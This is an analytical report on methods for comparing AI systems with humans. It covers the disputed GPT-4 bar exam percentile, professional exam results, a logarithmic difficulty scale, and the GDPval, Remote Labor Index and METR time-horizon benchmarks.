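OpenAI cited score distributions for its other percentiles but gave no source for its bar exam percentile. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. Eric Martínez looked for the source of the figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam, wrote in a footnote to a draft paper that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts online came from Illinois, which published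 them until 2019 for a similar exam of its own. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart, while GPT-4's 298 is at about the 68th on the latest July chart.

February test-takers are a weaker group because most failed in July and are retaking the exam. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 test-takers were repeating it. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Nationally, the mean on the multiple-choice half was still lower in February 2026, at 131.2 (ABA Journal, *Multistate Bar Examination mean score inches up for February exam*), than the July mean of 140.7 reported by NCBE (2026).

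July's test-takers include repeaters too, about 23% nationally, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among people taking the exam for the first time. Official data put their mean multiple-choice score at 143.8. Examiners scale the written half to match, so he took the mean total to be 287.6. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York, using

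σ = (x − μ)/z

where σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a bell curve has the observed share of failures below it. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then (298 − 287.6)/35, or 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile.

He then removed everyone who failed by scoring below 270, about 31% of first-time takers. GPT-4 had beaten 62% of the original group. Subtracting the 31% who failed from both the 62% and the full 100% leaves 31 out of 69, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of those who passed. His results section gives this figure, but his abstract gives the 48th percentile, which his conversion table shows for a score of 300.

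| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that first-time takers are the most accurate comparison, unless the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer, in which case the comparison should be with people who passed. But selecting people by their results on the same exam lowers the percentile of everyone who remains, so a candidate who just passes with 270 is at the 31st percentile of first-time takers and the 0th percentile of those who passed. First-time takers are the better choice for most purposes because they haven't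 been selected by score and nobody appears among them twice.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Their main claim, that GPT-4 passed, doesn't depend on the dispute, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark and Martínez agrees that only very large grading errors could reverse the result. The 90th percentile is also roughly right for February test-takers. But OpenAI wrote only "test takers", and few readers would have guessed that this meant mostly people who had already failed. Even after the correction, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (July 2026) still cites a result near the 90th percentile of human candidates.

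Even a well-chosen group of test-takers changes from year to year. NCBE's July mean score fell from 142.4 in 2025 to 140.7 in 2026, when ten jurisdictions had moved to a new version of the exam. A model with the same score in both years would therefore have ranked higher in 2026.

### Doubts about GPT-4's score

All of these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being correct. The multiple-choice half of that score is reliable. Martínez ran the questions 50 times and got an average of 75.6% correct, compared with 75.7% in the original experiment.

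GPT-4's score on the written half of the bar exam is much less certain. Official graders are trained, follow detailed guidance for each question, and practise on 30 sample essays until they agree on the marks. Katz and colleagues were trained lawyers, but they didn't report using a rubric or being trained to grade the bar exam. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland. Those answers had no published marks, though the people who wrote them had passed. Katz and colleagues also knew at first that they were grading GPT-4, but they later gave blinded samples to other lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded theirs.

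Katz and colleagues argued that any errors were unlikely to be large enough to turn a pass into a fail. That is reasonable, but working out a percentile requires a more precise score than establishing a pass. Martínez calculated that if the true score on the written half were nine points lower, GPT-4's rank on that half would fall from the 48th percentile of July test-takers to the 31st, and to below the 5th among people who passed. He also points out that GPT-4 did poorly on other exams that involve writing. It was between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, and at about the 54th on the GRE's writing section, where GPT-3.5 did equally well. These exams test other kinds of writing, so the results are only indirect evidence that the bar essays were marked generously.

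GPT-4 may also have seen some of the questions during training. OpenAI reran each exam without any questions it found in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores, but it disclosed almost nothing about the data. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that nobody can judge the significance of the result without that information, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes that outsiders can't verify the claim that no bar questions had leaked. Martínez adds that people take the exam without books, while a model in effect takes it with books open because its parameters hold much of what it read in training. This objection applies even if no questions leaked. It doesn't make the score wrong, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of the skills it would indicate in a person.

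The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of reference group. When Martínez only told GPT-4 to answer the multiple-choice questions, it got 70.9% right, which is the 70th percentile of July test-takers. When he added worked examples and told it to respond as if it were taking the bar exam, it got 79.5%, the 95th percentile. That gap is bigger than the one between using February and July test-takers as the reference group for the whole exam. The tailored prompt isn't obviously unfair, since human candidates also prepare for the exam's format, but a single published percentile doesn't show which prompt was used.

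### Later models on professional exams

Newer models are well ahead of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed 13 to 23 of 200 bar exam questions, which means they got 88.5% to 93.5% right. Descrybe sells a competing legal product, so it has no reason to overstate their scores. In Martínez's study, 79.5% was enough for the 95th percentile of July test-takers, so all three models would be above that level if the two sets of questions were about equally hard.

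Results in finance are similar. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and several other models passed mock versions of all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams. The best scores were 97.6% on Level I and 94.3% on Level II. It concludes that such models surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level analysts. But a mock exam leaves out most of what an analyst does at work, so the scores support only the narrower claim that the models know what candidates have to know.

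AI models still show a weakness in written answers. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave GPT-5.5 their law school final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that its eight grades ranged from A+ to B+, which the professors called "a good performance but far short of superhuman". OpenAI's o3 had earned grades from A+ to B a year earlier, and ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* describes the newer model as not noticeably better. The grading scale could explain part of this apparent plateau, because an answer better than any student's gets the same A+ as the best student's, but it can't explain the B+. The test took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

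*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), which compared models with the top human scorers on Indian legal exams, shows the sharpest contrast between multiple-choice and written formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorers' marks on all four multiple-choice exams, by an average of 25.3 points on one of them. But on a written paper about leading cases, five graders gave its answers an average of 62.4 and the human answers 74.4.

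### Where percentiles run out

Gemini's 25-point lead over the best candidates puts it at the 100th percentile, but a one-point lead would too, so percentiles can't rank systems that have beaten every candidate.

Percentiles become imprecise near the top of the scale. On a bell curve, the gap between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles is about 0.76 standard deviations, roughly the same as the gap between the 50th and the 78th, but it disappears on a chart that rounds both figures down to 99. There are also few people at the top to compare with. The top 0.1% of the 44,472 people who took the multiple-choice bar exam in July 2026 is about 44 people. Among the 1,255 trainee surgeons, it is one person, whose rank depends partly on luck.

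Many exams also have a ceiling. In biology, 15% of students shared the top mark. Test-takers also may not be aiming for the highest possible score. Martínez points out that bar candidates have little professional reason to do better than pass, so their top scores may understate what they could achieve. Law school applicants have a stronger incentive to score high because they compete on their scores.

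A series of percentiles is therefore poor evidence about whether AI progress is speeding up. If a system improved at a steady rate, its percentile would rise quickly through the middle of the distribution, as the OpenAI models' did on the surgery exam, and then barely change near the 99th percentile.

### A scale for the whole world population

The logarithmic scale that Romero and colleagues propose avoids the crowding at the top of a percentile scale. It sets a task's difficulty at L = −log<sub>B</sub>(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed. With a base of 10, a task that 2% of people could do has a difficulty of about 1.7, and one that 0.02% could do has a difficulty of about 3.7. The corresponding percentiles, 98 and 99.98, are almost the same. An AI system's level depends on the difficulty of the tasks it can handle.

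The logarithmic scale also has an upper limit. With eight billion people in the world, a task only one person could do has a difficulty of 9.9, and a task nobody could do has no finite value. The scale separates systems far better than a percentile does, but it can't measure how far a system has gone beyond every human.

Romero and colleagues started from five sources of human results:

| Source | People tested | Questions |
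|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-old students in 57 countries | Reading, mathematics and science |
| TIMSS | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 in dozens of countries | Mathematics and science |
| ICAR | Large online samples, with about three-quarters of the original one in the United States | Number and letter series, verbal reasoning |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 people from a British cohort aged 40 to 69 | 13 reasoning questions in two minutes |
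| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and the UK | 401 questions, from simple arithmetic to advanced science |

They then used language models to convert each group's success rate into one for the world. In one PISA question, for example, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% of the students in the sample got it right. If everyone in the world did equally well, the question's difficulty would be 0.72. They prompted the language model to estimate the success rate of a randomly chosen person, allowing for factors such as what people forget after leaving school. If the model answered 10%, the difficulty would rise to 1.

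The language models predicted a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, with an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. They were clearly useful on ICAR, where assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup gave an average error of about 7 points. On TIMSS they made the ordering of the questions worse. The subgroups' own success rates had a correlation of about 0.83 with the full results (1 would be perfect agreement), while the models' estimates had correlations between 0.53 and 0.71.

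The team also used the estimates to adjust an existing framework that grades questions from 0 to 5 on 18 abilities. One step up that scale increases difficulty by very different amounts depending on the ability. For volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person, one step cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32, compared with about 5 for knowledge and only 1.6 for comprehension. Romero and colleagues say that, with the abilities on a common scale, current AI systems stood higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. They state this in their introduction without a table of the systems' levels, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. If this is right, exams that mainly reward knowledge will make AI systems look more capable at the rest of a profession than they are.

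Nobody can check the estimates for the world, which is still the main weakness. The language models also disagree widely. On one set of TIMSS questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual results by an average of 9 percentage points, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. These estimates can't all be close to the truth, and an error of that size could substantially change a question's difficulty.

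The errors also differ systematically between countries. The models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this Western bias and expect better training data and calibration to improve the method.

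They also acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so an AI system can beat the average over everyone more easily than the average of healthy, educated adults. They reply that the world population only sets the units of the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water do for temperature. Researchers could still place lawyers, 15-year-olds or any other group on the same scale and compare an AI system with them.

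## How are AI systems compared with people doing paid work?

Exams test part of what a profession requires, but employers pay for finished work. Researchers have compared AI systems with working people by asking experts when they expect machines to match human workers, by having professionals compare pieces of work without knowing who made them, and by judging whether a client would accept a whole project. Results for the same model can differ greatly between these methods. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that graders preferred work by OpenAI's GPT-5 to a professional's in 39% of comparisons. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 did acceptable work on 1.7% of freelance projects.

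### McKinsey's expert estimates

In June 2023 the consultancy McKinsey published estimates of when technology would match the median person, and when it would match the top 25%, on a list of capabilities that people use at work. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* projects that AI will reach the median on most of these capabilities by the end of this decade, and compete with the top 25% of people on all of them before 2040. Some of these dates are 40 years earlier than those in the 2017 edition, which came out before generative AI.

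The dates are experts' judgements, given as ranges of years. McKinsey's median depends on the experts' idea of an ordinary worker. Measuring a median would require scores from a sample of workers on a fixed set of tasks.

McKinsey also estimated, in *The economic potential of generative AI*, that existing technology could automate activities taking up 60% to 70% of employees' time, compared with half in the earlier estimate. These figures cover activities the technology could do, whether or not any employer would find automating them worthwhile. According to McKinsey's *Automatic for the people*, generative AI raised the potential for automation from 73% to 90.5% for processing data and from 24% to 45% for dealing with stakeholders, but only from 45% to 46% for unpredictable physical work.

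Expert estimates can cover future systems and physical and social work that is hard to turn into a test, while a test measures only systems that already exist. But nobody can check the estimates until the predicted dates arrive. The experts had a good reason to revise them between 2017 and 2023, because the technology had changed. Some dates moved by 40 years in that period, so another surprise could move them a long way again.

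### GDPval's blind comparisons

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Its name refers to gross domestic product, because the company chose the tasks by their economic weight:

1. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. Within each sector it picked the occupations with the highest total wages, usually five, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital. An AI model made that classification using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation does. The resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.
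3. Professionals in those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. They had at least four years' experience and an average of 14. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by a professional. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.
4. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour. Every model made three attempts at each task and three people graded each attempt, which comes to 1,980 judgements per model.

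*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a typical task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer as an Excel file. In another, a government service representative answers a question about a savings plan by email.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI model, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Presentation also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much the graders judged the work as a paying customer would and how much they relied on superficial features.

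When the benchmark launched, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI designed the benchmark and ran the tests, but a competitor's model came first, which is somewhat reassuring. However, counting ties as successes makes the model look closer to matching the professionals than it was. If graders call 20% of comparisons a tie, two equally good professionals would each win 40%, so each would match or beat the other 60% of the time.

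By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. It lost the other 26% of comparisons, so it was clearly ahead of the professionals on these tasks even without counting the ties. In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* described the company's newer model as state of the art in professional work, but "state of the art" is a comparison with other models. Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval that also compares models only with one another, using an AI judge and no human work.

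Graders often disagreed about which piece of work was better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ as 1 − |H₁ − H₂| and found that it averaged 71%. Two graders choosing among the three verdicts at random would average 56%.

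If some of this disagreement is grader error, it pulls every model's score towards 50%. Suppose each comparison has a correct winner and graders pick the wrong one 18% of the time, so that they agree with each other about 70% of the time. A model that should win 40% of comparisons would then win about 44%, and one that should win 85% would win about 72%. Grader error would therefore have raised the scores of the weaker models of 2025, and it may understate the lead of later ones.

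### Why a 50% win rate is not the 50th percentile

A win rate is an average over tasks, unlike a percentile, which gives a worker's rank among other workers. For each task, let *q* be the share of workers whose work the AI system would beat. If the system faces a randomly chosen worker on each task, its expected win rate is the average of *q* over all the tasks.

An average worker might have a *q* of about 50% on every task. A system that beats everyone on half the tasks and loses to everyone on the other half also averages 50%, because its *q* is 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. An employer would treat the two differently, because the system could take over half of the tasks completely, if the employer knew which half, but would be useless for the others.

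Win rate and percentile can differ a lot even for an ordinary worker. Suppose the quality of each person's work varies from task to task, with a spread three times as large as the spread of average skill between people, and both follow bell curves. A worker at the 90th percentile of skill would beat a randomly chosen colleague only about 62% of the time, because luck and the choice of task would decide many of the comparisons. Converting a win rate into a percentile requires knowing how consistent workers are, which can't be estimated from GDPval because it has only one professional's version of each task.

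GDPval's professionals were also better qualified than a random sample of people in their occupations. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants and looked for people with a record of promotion and professional recognition. A system that matched them on every task would probably rank well above the median worker in the same job.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork who had already done the work for clients. The projects include architectural drawings, product animations, video games and data analysis. The freelancers reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours on each project, and the average price was about $633.

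An AI agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare what it produces with the freelancer's work and choose one of three verdicts:

- A reasonable client would reject the AI's work, because it meets the brief less well or is of much lower quality.
- A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's.
- It meets the same standard and is better overall.

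The majority verdict decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that receive either of the two favourable verdicts. At launch the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was last of the six agents at 0.8%, or two projects, so the ranking at that stage meant little. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent made an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for data visualisations.

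Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but people agree easily when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. They also audited every deliverable that the evaluators had marked as a success, and this audit supports the low scores at launch better than the agreement figure does.

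The freelancers score 100% by definition, because their own work sets the standard. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes produce worse work than the first, and so would also score below 100%. The index therefore measures how often AI matches a successful piece of professional work, but not how often people would.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the same results as of July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Import AI (2026) gives a top score of 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 15.8% is about five points either way, too small for chance to explain the rise from 2.5%.

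Better test conditions explain part of the improvement. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software installed. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised its work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models. But Claude Opus 4.5 had already had more time and better software, and it scored only 3.75%. So the models themselves have probably improved a lot, although no test has separated their effect from that of the newest set-up.

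People still have to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge could go wrong. The model submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which a judge would have noticed only by opening the 3D file.

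### Why the two results are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Written by professionals for the benchmark | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Text and office documents | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Standard | At least as good as a professional's work | The same, and a client would accept it |
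| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later high score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The stricter wording of the Remote Labor Index's rule explains little of the gap between its results and GDPval's. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing entries on GDPval, they judged only about 29% bad or catastrophic. They most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the human version. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, no more than about 18% of its work on GDPval was unfit for use, while more than 98% of its work on the Remote Labor Index failed.

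The type of file matters much more. GDPval mostly requires writing and research, which language models are good at. According to Brand and Burnham, the Remote Labor Index favours multimedia work because evaluators had to be able to judge the output by looking or listening. An agent drawing a house has to keep the design consistent from every angle and check the result visually, and the agents of 2025 were bad at noticing their own visual mistakes. The work was also harder because Photoshop and some other standard design programs don't run on the Linux system the agents used.

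Task length helps explain AI performance on some benchmarks but not others. On GDPval, models won most often on tasks that took people less than two hours and did worse as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human working time rose. METR's time horizon, which rates an AI system by the length of task it can complete, assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, and that assumption fits these projects badly. An agent can finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person would write out quickly. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that take about two hours. Its best score in February 2026 was only 30%, although its designers had chosen tasks that were hard for AI.

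Large projects give an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the project. If a project has 20 parts and the agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it completes the project only 36% of the time. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 automatically graded professional tasks, shows this effect in November 2026. The leading system, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, earned 77.4% when partial work counted but fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 42.6%. Neither system's results have a human baseline.

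A serious mistake can also cost an employer much more than a good piece of work is worth. About 3% of the GPT-5 failures that graders reviewed were catastrophic, such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. These failures make up at most 2% of all its work, but they would matter to an employer far more than a win rate shows, because it counts an insulting email and a slightly dull one as one loss each.

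Both benchmarks give the AI everything it needs at the start, which helps explain why they are easier than ordinary work but explains less about why their scores differ. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the answer. Graders considered 89% of the normal prompts well specified, but many real assignments are much vaguer.

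GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out some kinds of work, which probably affects their scores in opposite directions. GDPval excludes work that depends on conversation, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software, all of which would probably have made the benchmark harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index excludes some work for practical reasons, including back-end programming, which evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web browser. Current models are relatively good at programming, so this exclusion probably lowered their scores. Neither benchmark measures performance across remote work as a whole.

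Defenders of the benchmarks reply that the two measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues accept that GDPval shows AI close to human level at certain tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web research, and take this as evidence that AI can help people with their work. They designed their own index to measure whether AI can complete projects alone. Scores on both have also risen substantially, and Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found broad, continuous improvement across more than 6,000 text-based workplace tasks. Because the two benchmarks measure different things, the low score on one doesn't prove that the high score on the other is false, and neither score can support a claim about paid work in general.

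### Tasks and jobs

Even perfect scores on these benchmarks would not show that AI could do a whole job. GDPval's 220 graded tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for the same occupations, or about 14%. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Adding tasks would improve coverage, but a job also includes work that is hard to list, such as deciding what needs doing, finding out what a client wants, coordinating with colleagues and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models seemed to do less well in occupations that depend on relationships built over time, or on judgement that goes beyond the data.

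Handing a task to AI also creates new work, because someone has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the expected time for a task when a professional tries the model once and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time a person needs to review its work (109 minutes on average), w is the model's win rate, and H is the time a person needs to do the task (404 minutes on average). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as a person if nobody checked its work. Its win rate was 39%, so the formula gives a total of about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 12% faster than working alone. GPT-4o, an older model, won 12.5% of the time, and the professional would have been quicker without it. If a newer model's work were good enough 74% of the time and nothing else changed, the total would fall to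 about 219 minutes, nearly twice as fast as working alone.

These estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and assume the professional's work never needs checking. They may help explain why high scores have more often pointed to a change in how people work than to their replacement. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Suppose a person spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks AI can do well, and checking the results takes about a quarter of that time. The week's work would then take about 22 hours. The job would still exist, although an employer with several such workers might keep fewer of them.

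Freelancers are more exposed, because an accepted project is most of what a client pays them for. Mazeika and colleagues also argue that AI differs from earlier automation. When calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people could learn work that calculators couldn't do, but an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. They acknowledge that a perfect score on their index would not show that an AI can do all remote work, since the index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with people.

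## What does the length of a task in human working time tell us?

Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are meaningful only for each benchmark's own tasks. The research organisation METR instead measures AI systems in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

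A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model works alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which has five steps:

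1. Collect tasks. The original set had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Time skilled people on them. METR pays contractors, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where no reliable human time exists, it uses an estimate.
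3. Run the AI model on every task, usually six to eight times, and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same distance as going from ten to twenty.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

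The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging it gives the horizon for any success rate p, which is h(1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>.

For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the 50% horizon, h, was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The ratio between them is 10.7, or about 3.4 doublings, so β is about 0.58 and the curve is shallow. The predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 2<sup>0.58</sup>), or 40%, at twice the 50% horizon (nearly ten hours), and only 60% at half the horizon. The model is therefore expected to fail many tasks shorter than 4 hours 49 minutes and complete many longer ones.

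The curve falls more slowly than it would if a model had a fixed chance of going wrong in every minute of human work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores that simpler idea, under which the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If this held exactly for Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, and success at twice the 50% horizon would be 25%. Opus 4.5 did worse than a fixed chance of failure would predict on short tasks and better on long ones, so length can't be the only thing that makes a task hard for it.

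METR's results for individual tasks are consistent with this. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether a user sees a 50% success rate therefore depends partly on which tasks they have.

### The series and its doubling times

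In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table compares the old and new 50% horizons. METR measured the last two models only on the enlarged set.

| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
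| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | | at least 16 h |

The time in which the best horizon doubles depends on the starting year and on the tasks:

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

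Doubling times are shorter for recent periods with both sets of tasks, which suggests that progress sped up. But changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time for the same recent period, because it lowered GPT-4's estimate by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling times for the whole period match partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of re-testing them.

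Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly five doublings beyond Opus 4.5's horizon. Five doublings would take about 15 months if each takes 89 days, or about 32 months if each takes 196 days.

METR made a further correction on 3 March. Its fitting program had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The table's figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the figures from January do not.

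### Why the scale ran out at the top

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks that are too hard for it. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for five of the 31. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", and reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

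With so few long tasks, failures on very short ones can distort the result. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a task that takes a person a minute, so occasional failures on such tasks flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are hardly any tasks to constrain it. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

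A handful of tasks can affect the estimate just as much. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from the five AI research tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material.

The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because these times are noisy, the longest are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure of the size. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, which has the opposite effect by making hard tasks look shorter than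 they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting those failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single model's position on it. The main exception would be an error that grows with task length, which could change the doubling time as well. Such an error could arise if, for instance, METR's contractors were more skilled on the harder tasks.

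*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI well overall, but that difficulty rises little between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could pass through the roughly four doublings in that range with a fairly small gain in ability, so doublings at different points on the scale need not represent equal progress.

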